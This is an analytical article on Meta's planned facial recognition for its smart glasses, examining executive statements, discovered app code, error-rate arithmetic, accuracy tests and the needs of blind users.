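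The accusation that Meta lied outright is therefore mostly wrong, but Meta did mislead people. Anyone who believed the June attacks on WIRED would have concluded that it had the main facts wrong, and the July interview shows that it did not. This also affects how much weight Bosworth's assurances about storage and strangers deserve, since Meta offered them only after journalists had found the code. In 2021, Jerome Pesenti had promised that Meta would be open about how it planned to use facial recognition on future devices. Bosworth partly kept that promise, but only after WIRED had described much of the system.

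Social Media Today also speculates that Meta may have hoped to weaken the early backlash and then launch quietly. This suspicion is reasonable, since the 2025 memo expressed the hope that critics would be busy elsewhere. However, an executive who wanted a quiet launch would be unlikely to describe the feature on a podcast a month after the scandal. Meta may have changed its approach once the plan was public, or Bosworth may have discussed the feature only because Thompson asked a good question.

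### How his position had changed since 2023

Bosworth had wanted a feature like this for years. In the December 2023 interview, Semafor asked whether Meta would ever make glasses that tell wearers whom they are looking at. He began with people who have prosopagnosia, or face blindness, and cannot recognise faces, then said that "all of us have this problem". He argued in the same order in 2026, moving quickly from a disability to the general public.

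| | December 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main examples | People with face blindness, then everyone | Blind people, veterans with brain injuries, then everyone |
| Whom the glasses would recognise | People the wearer has met or knows | People the wearer met in person with the glasses on |
| How the glasses would learn a face | The wearer asks permission, the other person agrees, and the wearer tells the glasses to remember | The person gives a name, or the wearer tells the glasses to remember |
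| Legal obstacles he named | Biometric privacy laws in Texas and Illinois | None in the quoted passages |

The 2026 version is narrower in that it would recognise only people the wearer has met while wearing the glasses. In 2023, Bosworth mentioned "a friend of mine that I haven't seen in 10 years" as someone the glasses might recognise. Meta did not sell camera glasses ten years before that, so it would have had to take the friend's faceprint from other pictures, such as old Facebook photos. The 2026 rule excludes this, so a new wearer would start with an empty gallery, and a blind person would have to add family and friends one by one.

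The more important change is in the bystander's role. In Bosworth's 2023 example, the wearer asks, "do you mind if I just remember your face?", and the other person agrees. He called this "a very high friction consent flow", meaning that it takes a lot of effort each time. His July 2026 example, in the passages quoted, keeps the instruction to the glasses but leaves out the request for permission and the reply. Asking permission was the strongest safeguard for other people in the earlier version. An example from a conversation is weak evidence of Meta's plans, though, and the company could still require consent.

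He was also more open about the law in 2023. He told Semafor that the Texas and Illinois biometric laws would stop him even if the other person agreed, and he called them "bad laws". Facebook had settled the Illinois case by then, but Texas was still suing.

Bosworth complained that those laws prevented him from "even doing the scan on somebody to determine if they're in the set". So he understood in 2023 that the glasses would have to scan people who might turn out to be strangers, and he saw this as a legal problem. In July 2026, he assured Thompson that the feature was not for identifying strangers, which does not rule out scanning them.

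Later events have cast doubt on two of his other statements from 2023. He said nobody was trying to build a tool for identifying random people. Less than a year later, two Harvard students built one with Meta's glasses, as a warning, and in early 2026 Meta was considering an option that would have recognised some people the wearer did not know. He also thought recognising acquaintances was reasonable "by even the most stringent standards of privacy advocates". In April 2026, 75 organisations told Meta to abandon facial recognition on its glasses, although they wrote before Bosworth had described the version limited to people the wearer has met.

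Between the two interviews, Bosworth also spoke about how people would get used to the glasses. At a question session with journalists in June 2026, about two weeks before the Thompson episode, he compared them to the first camera phones, which had also caused controversy. "There is this social learning thing that has to happen," he said, as quoted in *Meta Thinks 'Social Learning' Can Fix Smart Glasses' Privacy Problems* (Pero, 2026). He added that Meta tries to be open about what the glasses can do and to make the people around the wearer comfortable too.

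Pero, who writes for the technology site Gizmodo, agreed that social norms matter and that no company can create them by decree. But he saw "social learning" as Meta's way of leaving the problem to everyone else. He argued that Meta could have improved privacy in the new range of glasses it had just designed. Yet it announced no measures to make the recording light harder to disable, no optional camera cover, and no change in how it handles users' data.

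Bosworth was talking about camera glasses in general, and for those the comparison is reasonable, since people did get used to camera phones. It is a much weaker defence of facial recognition. Tolerating being photographed by strangers does not mean accepting that a camera may also store a faceprint with a name. People also can't get used to a practice they don't notice, and nothing about a pair of glasses shows a bystander whether the software is looking for a match. Nor does the public always come to accept camera glasses. Pero recalls that it rejected Google Glass, which Google released in 2013.

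## How recognition limited to people the wearer has met would work

In June, outsiders examined code that Meta had already written, and in July Bosworth described whom the glasses would recognise. Meta hasn't confirmed that the code and his description concern the same product, but they are consistent enough to trace the steps from the wearer's first meeting with David, the acquaintance in Bosworth's example, to the glasses naming him.

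### From an introduction to a name

Suppose David meets the wearer at a party and either introduces himself or hears the wearer tell the glasses to remember him, as in the interview Social Media Today quotes. The system needs David's picture and name at about the same time, so the camera has to be on while he or the wearer speaks. Meta has not said whether the phone or a server would process the speech. If a recording of the introduction went to Meta, the company could learn David's name even though his faceprint stayed on the phone.

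The next step is enrolment, in which the app computes David's faceprint and stores it with his name. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, examined the June code itself and found that NameTag's faceprints are lists of 2,048 numbers. If each number takes four bytes, a common format, one faceprint needs about 8 kilobytes and 200 need about 1.6 megabytes, roughly as much as one photo. A phone can easily hold that, so Meta would not need to store the faceprints of a wearer's acquaintances on a server to save space.

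The quality of the first picture probably matters more than its size. To set up face recognition on a phone, the owner looks at the camera and turns their head, but people at a party won't do this for someone else's glasses. If the only picture shows David half turned away in a dim room, the system is more likely to fail to recognize him later. Saving several pictures or adding new ones at later meetings could reduce the problem, but Bosworth did not say whether the system would do either.

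Meta's technology chief said the device would encrypt the data it stores. Meta has not said who would hold the encryption key, whether the phone's ordinary cloud backup would include the gallery, or how wearers would move the gallery to a new phone.

Some weeks later, David comes into view again. The glasses take a picture and pass it to the phone, which computes a new faceprint. Bosworth did not say whether the glasses would look for faces all the time or only when the wearer asks, which is probably the largest gap in his account. If a blind wearer asks who is in the room, the camera needs to run only briefly. To remind the wearer of David's name as he walks up, the glasses would have to take pictures continually, which would use more battery and scan many more people. According to EFF, the feature would have processed every new face in the glasses' line of sight. This fits continuous use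 better, but it doesn't establish how often the camera would have run.

If the new faceprint matches one in the gallery, the app alerts the wearer. The alert in the June code read "Person recognised", according to The Next Web, and SAN reports that it would have appeared on the phone. That would be little help at a party, where the wearer would have to take out the phone to check a name. But Meta's glasses can already read notifications aloud, as Kaspersky notes, so they could also speak the name. Meta has not said whether the glasses would add a warning when the score is only just high enough to count as a match.

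At least part of this sequence worked on real hardware. EFF reports that a researcher connected a phone to a computer in debug mode, a setting meant for developers, and added a face to the app's database with a few commands. The glasses then detected that face when it came into view. The experiment is good evidence that Meta had built a working matching system, but it used only one manually added face, so we can't estimate an error rate from it. It also bypassed the introduction, so we don't know how much of the enrolment step Meta had finished.

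EFF describes the code as "present and active", which sounds stronger than other accounts. *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature* (Campbell, 2026) cites a researcher who found that nothing was running or sending biometric data to Meta. Both can be true if a developer could start the code but it did not start by itself.

The June code also contains a hint that Meta already had acquaintances in mind. A version of the app from May called the feature "Connections" and invited people to "remember the people you met", according to Android Authority. This is close to what Bosworth said in July, and Meta wrote it before WIRED published anything, so he probably did not invent the restriction to acquaintances to calm critics. However, the text is only a label and does not show that the software would have refused to recognise anyone else.

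### Why the glasses would scan strangers

Bosworth agreed with Thompson that the feature was not about identifying unknown people. As with any facial recognition, though, the phone has to compute a faceprint of everyone it checks before it can tell that someone is unknown.

EFF objected in February, before outsiders had seen the code, that the glasses would have to examine strangers' faces to pick out the wearer's acquaintances. Its own analysis in June confirmed that NameTag would work this way. A better recognition model would not solve the problem, because any system that picks out acquaintances by their faces has to do this.

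Meta could still reduce the number of strangers it scans. The glasses could look for faces only when the wearer asks, or check only the face nearest the middle of the picture. They could also skip faces too small to match reliably, which would make the results more accurate. Bosworth mentioned none of these limits in the quoted passages.

Some readers may think that a scan lasting a fraction of a second does a stranger no harm if it finds no match. That is reasonable only if the phone deletes the face data immediately. Others object to the scan itself because nobody asked the stranger. Whether the scan is lawful is a separate question.

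### Deleting an unmatched face or keeping it

If the app deletes an unmatched faceprint immediately, the phone keeps no record of the stranger for a thief to steal, the wearer to search later, or Meta to collect through a future update.

Kaspersky and SAN report that, under the June code, the app would have cropped and indexed each face it could not match and saved it in a folder labelled "Pending". According to The Next Web, the folder would have held the pictures as well as the faceprints. Meta removed the folder along with most of the other code, and declined to tell WIRED how long the app would have kept these faces.

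Meta has not explained the folder's purpose, but there are two plausible guesses. A wearer may realise only after a conversation that they want to remember someone, and the app could then offer a list of recent faces to name. The app could also use the pictures to recompute faceprints whenever Meta improved its recognition model, since faceprints from different models usually can't be compared.

The effect on strangers does not depend on the purpose. If a wearer passes 500 strangers a day and the app keeps them all, the phone will hold 182,500 unmatched faces after a year, though some will be repeated sightings of the same person. The faceprints alone would take up about 1.5 gigabytes, which a modern phone can easily store. Because the app indexes the faces, software could search them later. If the wearer learned the name of a woman on their morning train, the app could in principle find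 every earlier time the glasses had captured her face. If it also stored times and places, the wearer would have a record of her movements. The published accounts of the code mention neither, but Bosworth said that veterans want to know their "history with this person", and a folder like this is one way to provide it.

Nothing else in Bosworth's description requires the app to keep strangers' faces for long. If the wearer says "remember this person", the camera can take a picture then. For introductions, the app might need to keep faces briefly, in case David says his name just after turning away, but a minute would probably be enough. Meta could therefore promise to delete unmatched faces almost immediately and still offer nearly everything he described. It already makes such a promise for its checks on scam adverts, but not for the glasses.

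### Who could be in the gallery

In Bosworth's design, a new wearer's gallery starts empty and gains people only as the wearer meets them. According to MacRumors' *Meta Plans 'Name Tag' Facial Recognition for Ray-Ban Smart Glasses* (2026), the two versions Meta was weighing in February would instead have recognised the wearer's contacts on Meta's platforms or people with public accounts. Kaspersky reports that the version for public accounts would have covered Facebook and potentially WhatsApp and Messenger.

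| | People met with the glasses on (July) | Contacts on Meta's platforms (February) | People with public accounts (February) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely source of the reference picture | The glasses' camera | Profile or other photos held by Meta | Public photos held by Meta |
| Likely size of the gallery | Tens or hundreds | Hundreds or a few thousand | Many millions |
| Could it fit on a phone? | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
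| Must the wearer have met the person? | Yes | No | No |

The version for public accounts, in the last column, would be very hard to build without servers. The faceprints of 100 million people, at 8 kilobytes each, would fill about 800 gigabytes, more than most phones can hold. Meta could compress them, but searching so many on a phone would still be slow, and every phone would need constant updates. In practice, this version would need a central face database. Meta said in June that it was not building one, which came close to ruling this version out.

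Meta could build a version that recognises the wearer's contacts without a central gallery to search. The data for a thousand contacts takes up only about 8 megabytes, so Meta could send it to the phone and do all the matching there. The system would still recognise contacts who had never met the wearer in person or introduced themselves. Storing the data on the device therefore does not guarantee that the glasses recognise only people the wearer has met.

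This concern is more than theoretical because, in the June code, the app's database of faceprints was already set up to pull live updates from Meta, according to Kaspersky's account of WIRED's findings. Kaspersky suggests that Meta might fill the database from public profiles, but says this is a guess. The Next Web reports that WIRED asked Meta whether it had already created the face profiles that NameTag would use, and Meta declined to answer.

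The updates could have a harmless purpose, such as correcting a contact's name or restoring a wearer's own gallery on a new phone. They also carry data from Meta to the phone, so they are not evidence that the phone would send faces to Meta. But a gallery that only the wearer fills, and that never leaves the phone, has little need for live updates from a server. The connection suggests that at some stage Meta planned to add people in another way, or wanted to be able to.

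If the updates contained ready-made faceprints, Meta's servers would have to create or store them first, and Meta would find it hard to claim that it had no central face database. If they contained ordinary profile pictures instead, the phone could compute the faceprints itself, and Meta could truthfully deny having such a database even while wearers' phones recognised people from its platforms.

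Meta's licence from ROC covered facial recognition and liveness detection for its internal work on the glasses and supported up to 10 million faceprints, according to Biometric Update's *Meta licensed ROC facial recognition, liveness for smart glasses project*. If that limit applies to a single gallery, it is far more than Bosworth's design would need, since no wearer has met 10 million people.

But the limit may apply to all users together. At 200 acquaintances each, 10 million faceprints would cover 50,000 wearers, enough for a large trial but not a general launch. Covering the buyers of the more than 7 million pairs sold in 2025 alone would take over 1.4 billion. The 10 million figure might also just be a standard size in ROC's price list. It shows what Meta was allowed to do with the software but is weak evidence of what Meta planned. The Next Web reports that the app contained ROC's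 technology alongside Meta's own recognition system, and that Meta never switched ROC's technology on for users.

Liveness detection checks whether the camera is looking at a real person or at a photo, video or mask. Phones and banks use it to stop people from logging in with someone else's picture. On glasses, it could prevent a wearer from enrolling someone from a photograph, which would help enforce Bosworth's rule that the wearer must have met the person. It could also keep the glasses from naming an actor on a television screen. Biometric Update notes that Meta hasn't explained what it wanted the software for. Liveness detection wouldn't protect a stranger on the street, because the stranger is also a real person in front of the camera.

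### How often the glasses would give a wrong name

A small gallery makes mistakes less likely, but the wearer may still hear a wrong name surprisingly often. Meta has given no error rates for NameTag, so the following example is only illustrative.

Suppose the wearer has enrolled 200 people, and a comparison between two different people produces a false match once in 100,000 times. The chance that a stranger matches somebody, and so gets a wrong name, is

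1 − (1 − 0.00001)^200 ≈ 0.002, or 0.2 per cent.

Even if the system is right for 99.8 per cent of strangers, glasses that check 500 strangers in a day will give about one wrong name (500 × 0.002 = 1).

Suppose the wearer also meets 10 enrolled people that day and the glasses recognise 9 of them. The wearer hears 9 correct names and 1 wrong one, so 10 per cent of the names are wrong. This share is much higher than 0.2 per cent because the wearer passes 50 times as many strangers as acquaintances. The table changes one assumption at a time, keeping the 500 strangers and 9 correct names fixed.

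| People in the gallery | False match rate per comparison | Chance that a stranger gets a name | Wrong names per day | Share of all names that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 1 | 10% |
| 200 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02% | 0.1 | about 1% |
| 200 | 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 10 | about 52% |
| 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | nearly 100% | 500 | about 98% |
| 10 million | 1 in 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 500 | about 98% |

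With a false match rate ten times lower, the wearer would hear a wrong name about once every ten days. Even this lower rate would be too high for a gallery of 10 million people, because each stranger would resemble about ten of them closely enough to match. To limit errors to one wrong name a day, the system would need a false match rate of about 1 in 5 billion. A threshold that strict would also reject many correct matches. A version that recognized everyone with a public account would therefore be much harder to make reliable than the one Bosworth described.

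The number of wrong names also depends on when the glasses look for faces. In this example, if they check people only when the wearer asks, and so check 50 strangers a day instead of 500, the number falls to one every ten days with the same software.

The calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent and that each stranger is checked only once. Real glasses would capture the same face in many pictures, which could increase errors if one bad picture were enough for a match, or reduce them if the app required several pictures to match. The example also leaves out relatives. David's brother is much more likely than an average stranger to match David's faceprint, and the wearer is more likely to run into him.

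### What accuracy tests show

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known public tests of facial recognition, and the best systems make very few errors in them. In February 2023, software from the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88 per cent of faces in a test with 12 million police mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in most scenarios of the latest round, including every type of mugshot search. The older percentage is more useful here because a ranking doesn't show how often a product fails.

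Facial recognition has improved considerably over the past decade. In one example from slides by NIST's Patrick Grother, algorithms from 2024 and 2025 found a strong match where two from 2014 had failed.

The false match rates in the illustration are also realistic for good pictures. ROC (2025) reports that its software ranked third in NIST's tests of border photos, which compare travellers' pictures with their visa photos or with earlier border pictures. These tests set the threshold so that photos of different people match once in a million comparisons, the lowest of the three false match rates in the table above. ROC has an interest in presenting its results well, but the larger problem is that faces are much easier to recognise at a border than at a party, because the traveller stops, faces the camera and wants the system to succeed.

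NIST (2020) warned that its lowest error rates came from mugshots of people facing the camera, and that the rates rose with poorer pictures. It also distinguished two kinds of search. In an investigation, the software returns the most similar faces, however weak the match, and a person examines them. In an identification, it returns a name only when the score is above a threshold. Glasses that announce names perform identification, and only the wearer, who may be blind, can check the result. A buyer would therefore need to know how often the system gives a name to someone who isn't in the gallery, as well as its percentage of correct matches.

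In the same report, one version of an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC computed faceprints much faster than another but missed twenty times as many people. A phone that processes faces all day has limited power and may need a faster model, so results from a large computer may not apply.

Accuracy also differs between groups of people. A 2019 NIST study used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people from US government databases. In one-to-one comparisons, many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. Algorithms have improved since then, but NIST still publishes differences by age, sex and region of birth. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, last updated in March 2025, attributes false matches mainly to anatomical similarity between faces and reports that they happen even with pristine pictures, so better cameras would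 not remove them.

In that comparison, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold to give an overall false match rate of 0.00003, or 3 in 100,000. With 200 people in the gallery, this rate would produce about three wrong names among 500 strangers. NIST then measures the rate again for pairs of the same sex, age group and region of birth, who are harder to tell apart than random pairs. Many wearers' situation is closer to this, because the strangers around them often resemble their friends in age and origin. If the rate for a wearer's community were ten times that of the illustration, the wearer would hear ten wrong names a day instead of one, and more than half of all the names they heard would be wrong.

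NIST's figures do not directly measure how accurate face recognition would be on glasses. The 2019 study used no images from video surveillance or glasses, and Grother's slides list faces in video as a separate benchmark. A wearer's head moves, which blurs the picture, and people at a party rarely pose for the camera. These conditions mostly cause missed matches, so the 9 out of 10 in the illustration may be too high for a crowded room and too low for a conversation at arm's length. The Harvard students' video and the test in debug mode show that recognition through Meta's glasses is possible, but neither measured how often it fails. Before a launch, Meta would need to publish results from its own glasses in ordinary rooms, with separate figures for different groups and for blind wearers, who may not point the camera at a face.

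### What local storage protects

If the gallery stays on the phone, a single break-in at Meta would not expose everyone's acquaintances, and Meta could not give the police faceprints it does not have. Outsiders can also inspect an app much more easily than a server. EFF could confirm that the app contained NameTag by examining it, which it could not have done if the software ran only in Meta's data centres.

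Encryption mainly protects against theft. If a thief takes a locked phone or copies the file from it, the faceprints should be useless without the key. This matters for David because he can't change his face the way he could change a stolen password.

Encryption does not protect people whose faceprints are stored on the phone from someone who can unlock it, such as a controlling partner who knows the wearer's code. It also does not protect them from the app itself. The app normally has to decrypt the faceprints to compare faces, so whatever controls the app can use them. Biometric Update asks whether another app could get access to the data and whether the phone could one day synchronise it with Meta's servers, and encryption alone does not rule out either.

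The greatest weakness is that Meta can change the app. It added NameTag's parts through ordinary updates over several months and removed most of them in a day. Kaspersky notes that privacy advocates expect Meta could restore them just as easily. Another update could upload the gallery, keep unmatched faces for longer or add people the wearer has never met. Meta might first ask the wearer to accept new terms, but it would have no obvious way to ask David, who may not have an account or know that he is in the gallery.

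The rule that the wearer must have met someone also exists only in the software. The matching step works with any faceprint, whatever its source. After the researcher added a face with a few commands, the glasses detected it even though no introduction had taken place. That was an unfinished version on a phone in debug mode, and Meta could make a finished product much harder to manipulate. But some owners already disable the recording light on their glasses, and a few would probably try to add faces from photographs. Liveness detection might stop them if it ran every time someone enrolled a face, but not if they could put a faceprint directly into the database, as the researcher did.

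## The case for blind people and others who struggle to recognise people

Whether bystanders should accept the scanning that NameTag needs depends partly on how much NameTag would help the people Bosworth says it is for. The argument behind his examples is roughly that blind people and some others need to know who is around them, that facial recognition meets this need better than any less intrusive method, and that Meta should therefore offer it.

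### What blind people ask for

Facebook took part in the study closest to Meta's current idea. For *A Face Recognition Application for People with Visual Impairments*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2018) interviewed eight legally blind people aged 20 to 64 about their social lives. All eight said it would help to know who was near them. They ranked people's identity above their location, appearance and facial expressions.

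All of them could recognise friends by voice, but they usually had to walk around until a friend spoke. Some called out to ask who was there, which is awkward in a library and useless in a noisy restaurant. One woman had arranged to meet her blind husband inside the door of a shopping mall. They came in from different sides and stood about ten feet apart until a stranger told her he was there.

The interviewees also regarded this knowledge as a right, since sighted people get it just by looking. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier research with 365 older people with impaired vision, which found that recognising others was among their most common social difficulties.

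Bosworth's claim that it is blind people's "number one request" is harder to support. Gamage, Do and colleagues (2023), in *What do Blind and Low-Vision People Really Want from Assistive Smart Devices?*, asked 24 people (14 blind and 10 with low vision) for the five tasks they most wanted a smart device to do. Fifteen people named reading text, more than any other task, and detecting obstacles was the most common first choice, with six.

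At least one participant asked for "something that can identify people". Another described ideal glasses that would learn the names of people the wearer dealt with and later give a reminder when one of them was speaking. Bosworth described something very similar three years later.

These results are consistent with his claim, which was about the requests Meta receives. Meta's glasses can already read text aloud, so their owners have little reason to ask for it. Two users whom BridgingApps interviewed named reading and identifying items among their favourite features. Naming people could well be the most requested missing feature even if blind people need other features more.

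Meta spokesperson Erin Logan described the demand more cautiously, telling The Verge that the company "frequently" hears about interest in such a feature, according to a copy of the report on techyes. A Verge column otherwise critical of Meta, also copied on techyes, accepted that people had asked for the feature.

The main US organisations of blind people had a chance to ask for it that same month. The National Federation of the Blind (2026) passed 16 resolutions on 7 July, the day before Bosworth's interview. None of their titles mentions glasses or facial recognition. The one about Meta demands that the company stop introducing faults that make Facebook hard to use with a screen reader. The American Council of the Blind's *2026 Resolutions* (2026), from its convention a week later, covers Amazon's helpline and library funding, among other things, but not facial recognition. Such resolutions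 usually protest against barriers rather than request new products, so this is only weak evidence against Bosworth's claim.

The American Council of the Blind and Lighthouse Guild, a New York charity, work with Meta on its glasses. Meta's *The Future Is for Everyone* (2026) quotes Lighthouse Guild's president, Thomas Panek, who is blind, as saying he never leaves home without his pair. He is praising the glasses Meta already sells, which do not identify people by name.

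### Face blindness, brain injury and dementia

People with face blindness can see a face clearly but cannot tell whose it is. Estimates of how many people have the lifelong form are often around 2 per cent, though they vary with the test and the cut-off. Other people develop the condition after a stroke or head injury.

People with face blindness mainly need a name at the right moment. Since they can see, they can point the camera at the right person and check the name against the person's voice, haircut or coat. Bosworth's party example is a different problem, because he recognises the face but has forgotten the name.

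Brain injury can damage memory in many ways. Most of the injuries counted in published totals are mild, so the totals are a poor guide to how many people have lasting trouble remembering those they meet. The veterans Bosworth mentioned would need notes on earlier meetings, which intrude more on the other person's privacy than a name does.

His account of the veterans has some independent support. Noah Currier, who founded the Oscar Mike Foundation for disabled veterans, told Mother Jones (*Is Meta using disabled people to promote its glasses?*, 2026) that his team had worked with Meta for about three years. He said Meta had brought in veterans with memory loss, among others, early in the design of newer glasses. That shows Meta consulted such people, but not that they asked for facial recognition.

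Dementia affects far more people, about 57 million worldwide in 2021 by the World Health Organization's estimate. Someone in the later stages may fail to recognise a daughter or a regular carer. A gallery of ten or twenty relatives and carers might be enough, and all of them could consent beforehand. Such a small gallery would also produce fewer wrong names, but a wrong name could do more harm here, for instance if the wearer let a stranger into the house because the glasses had identified him as a nephew.

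Someone else would usually have to set up the glasses, and the wearer might not understand what they do. Other residents in a care home might not understand either. Mother Jones cites a law firm's warning that people with cognitive disabilities may not realise that such glasses contain a camera.

| Group | What the person lacks | What the glasses would have to supply | Likely gallery |
|---|---|---|---|
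| Blind people | Sight of who is present | Names, and preferably where each person is | Friends, relatives, colleagues |
| People with face blindness | The link between a face and a person | A name, quickly | The same, plus casual acquaintances |
| People with memory loss after brain injury | Names and shared history | A name and notes on earlier meetings | Mainly people met since the injury |
| People with dementia | Increasingly, even close relatives | A name and a relationship | A few relatives and carers |

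The best case for a feature that names people across a room is therefore that it would help blind people, while the best case for a very small gallery of stored faces is that it would help people with dementia. The user studies below all concern people with impaired vision, so they cannot show how well recognition would work for the other groups.

### How well recognition has helped so far

After their interviews, Zhao and colleagues built a prototype called Accessibility Bot, which ran in Facebook Messenger on a phone. It told the user how many faces were in the camera's view. When the user double-tapped the screen, it sent the picture to a server and read out the names of any Facebook friends it recognised. It could recognise only those of the user's 200 closest friends who had tag suggestions turned on. The system discarded each picture after the search.

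The team paid six legally blind people $100 a day to use the bot in their daily lives for a week. Four found it helpful. The two who were totally blind, and so closest to the people in Bosworth's example, gained least. They struggled to aim the phone and mostly did not find the bot helpful, though one of them rated it slightly better towards the end.

The recognition software had scored above 97 per cent on a standard set of photos. The participants' estimates of how often the bot had been right ranged from 20 to 90 per cent and averaged 63 per cent. Many of their photos were blurred or dark, or cut off parts of faces. The researchers did not keep the photos, to protect the people in them, so nobody knows the true error rate. One participant said she would rather trust a human, while another thought that even unreliable information was of some use to him.

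Glasses would solve part of this problem because they leave the hands free and their camera turns with the wearer's head. Recognition models have also improved since 2018. But aiming the camera still takes practice. Steve Kelley, a vision rehabilitation therapist who reviewed the Ray-Ban Meta glasses for the American Foundation for the Blind in 2025, often missed part of the scene on his right because the camera is on the left of the frame.

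The researchers added the double tap so that the bot would recognise people only when the user clearly intended it, which they hoped would reassure bystanders. All six participants wanted continuous recognition instead, because the tap was slow and shook the phone, and the answer often came too late. This is the most awkward finding for Meta, since the option that works best for blind wearers also scans the most strangers. Meta could offer a spoken command as a compromise, which would avoid the shaking but would not tell the wearer that a friend had just walked in.

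Microsoft tested a similar idea with blind children. Its PeopleLens headset speaks the names of known people as the child looks towards them, to help the child build a mental map of who is where. In 2022, Microsoft described it as a research prototype that was not for sale. The company was then recruiting children aged 5 to 11 in the United Kingdom for a three-month study led by the University of Bristol.

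Morrison, Cutrell and colleagues (2021) had already written and piloted a set of lessons for the headset. Three children aged 7, 11 and 13 used it at home and at school for 43 to 69 days, according to a summary on a11y-paradise. Their educators gave it the top score for usefulness in teaching social interaction. This is encouraging, but the sample was very small, and the educators were rating lessons they had taught themselves. A school can also ask every family for consent in advance, which a wearer at a party cannot do.

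Facial recognition can therefore meet the need for some people in some places. The studies are too small to show how often it would work for totally blind adults wearing ordinary glasses. Meta could do much to settle this by running a larger trial with that group and publishing the results.

### Tools that already name people

Blind people can already get devices and apps that recognise faces. They are also the best guide to how Meta might handle enrolment.

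| Tool | Form | How someone gets into the gallery | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| OrCam MyEye | Camera that attaches to the user's own glasses | The user photographs the person and adds a name | Zhao and colleagues, 2018 |
| Seeing AI | Microsoft phone app | The user photographs the person and adds a name | Zhao and colleagues, 2018 |
| Envision's glasses, made with Solos | Smart glasses for blind people | The wearer photographs the person and adds a name in the app | techyes, 2026 |

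The descriptions of OrCam and Seeing AI are old, and both products may have changed since. *AI-Powered Assistive Technologies for Visual Impairment* (2025) still lists OrCam MyEye as a device that speaks a friend's name during a conversation. Microsoft is working with Meta to bring hands-free AI for blind users to Meta's glasses. Saqib Shaikh, who created Seeing AI, discusses the project in Double Tap's *How Meta’s Glasses Could Be the iPhone Moment for Blind Users*. The project may not bring Seeing AI's face recognition to the glasses.

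With all three tools, the user must deliberately take a picture and type or speak a name. The other person will often notice and can object, but no step in the descriptions requires them to agree. Bosworth's "remember this person" route is similar. If Meta wanted to follow existing practice, it would leave out his other route, in which an introduction alone is enough.

Accessibility Bot gave the person being recognised more control than any of these tools. It could not name a friend who had turned tag suggestions off, though Facebook had switched the setting on for many people without asking them. David has no such setting in Bosworth's version. However, one participant complained that the bot could not recognise friends who were not on Facebook, a problem Bosworth's version would solve.

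These tools weaken the claim that blind people depend on Meta for recognition. Of the 24 people Gamage and colleagues interviewed, 14 used Seeing AI, three used OrCam and two used Envision's glasses, though not necessarily to recognise faces. Meta's defenders can reply that a phone app takes up a hand the user may need for a cane or a guide dog's harness, and that specialist glasses are expensive.

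### Less intrusive ways to learn who is there

The simplest alternative is for people to say who they are. A host can ask everyone to give their name at the start of a meeting, and a friend can say "it's David" as he comes over. This requires no device, and people can choose whether to identify themselves.

But spoken introductions depend on other people remembering to give them every time. Participants in the 2018 study particularly wanted help at large meetings where nobody introduced themselves and at loud parties where they could not pick out a voice. Spoken introductions can also become tiresome. A motion before the American Council of the Blind in July 2026 included a complaint about speakers who describe their clothes and hair at length. The convention voted it down, and nobody was objecting to speakers giving their names.

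Human helpers are another option. Kelley notes that Meta's glasses can connect hands-free to Be My Eyes, whose volunteers describe what the camera shows, and to the paid service Aira. A volunteer can tell the wearer that a tall man in a green coat is standing by the window, but doesn't know who he is. Using a helper also isn't obviously less intrusive than facial recognition, since a stranger watches live video of everyone in view.

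A better alternative might be for friends' phones to identify them. David could choose to share his name with the wearer once, and from then on his phone would send a coded signal that only the wearer's phone could read. The glasses would speak his name when he came near. No camera would scan anyone, strangers would be unaffected, and David could stop sharing at any time.

Researchers have built a related system for cameras, described in *BLINDSPOT* (2025). Bystanders signal whether they want a camera to show their face, and the device blurs or unblurs it accordingly. The device has to match each signal to the right face so that nobody can change someone else's choice. In another system, BystandARIA, small lights control the blurring, but linking each light to one person's face is still only a proposal, according to *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026).

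Sharing between phones has its own weaknesses. David must have his phone with him and switched on, and both phones need compatible software. The signal may show that he is within ten metres but not in which direction, although some newer phones can measure this. People also have to bother to set it up. Most of the people Zhao and colleagues interviewed in 2018 did not use the location-sharing apps of the time and phoned or texted their friends instead.

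For close family and regular colleagues, who would happily set it up, phone sharing could probably do most of what facial recognition does. Facial recognition has a clear advantage with people who would never install anything, such as a neighbour or someone the wearer met once at a conference. But these people have also not agreed to be recognised. So the claim that nothing less intrusive works as well is true mainly for people who have not consented.

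Many blind people would answer that sighted people do not ask permission to recognise their neighbours. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks David has a right to go unrecognised by people he has met. It works less well against objections to the method, because a sighted person who recognises him does not make a faceprint of everyone else in the street or rely on software that a company can change. The comparison with sight therefore supports telling a blind wearer that David is here, but not keeping the faces of people the wearer has never met.

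### What bystanders accept

People, including blind bystanders, are generally more willing to be on camera when the camera helps a disabled person. Participants in *If sighted people know, I should be able to know* (2022), all of them visually impaired, felt more comfortable if the person with the camera had a disability and used it as an aid. Five of them still objected to its use in very sensitive places. One accepted a blind person using camera glasses to find the right public toilet, but thought the wearer should turn them off before going in.

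Acceptance also depends on what the software infers about people. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of aids for blind people, summarises a study by Akter and colleagues with 128 visually impaired people and 136 sighted bystanders. The visually impaired participants most wanted to know about expressions, gestures and activities, the information bystanders were least willing to share, especially with smart glasses. In a study by Lee and colleagues, blind people wearing a prototype walked past sighted participants, who became more reserved once they learned what the system could infer.

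The first of these studies is somewhat reassuring for Meta, since Bosworth described a feature that names people rather than describing their moods. But it also casts some doubt on his ranking of blind people's wishes, because Akter's visually impaired participants did not put identity first. Lee's result is more worrying for Meta, because if people become warier as they learn more, their tolerance in surveys may partly reflect not knowing what the glasses do.

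Bystanders can also be more tolerant only if they know that the wearer is disabled. They can't tell this from a pair of Ray-Bans, as they could from a white cane. Yet many blind people understandably prefer a device that doesn't mark them out.

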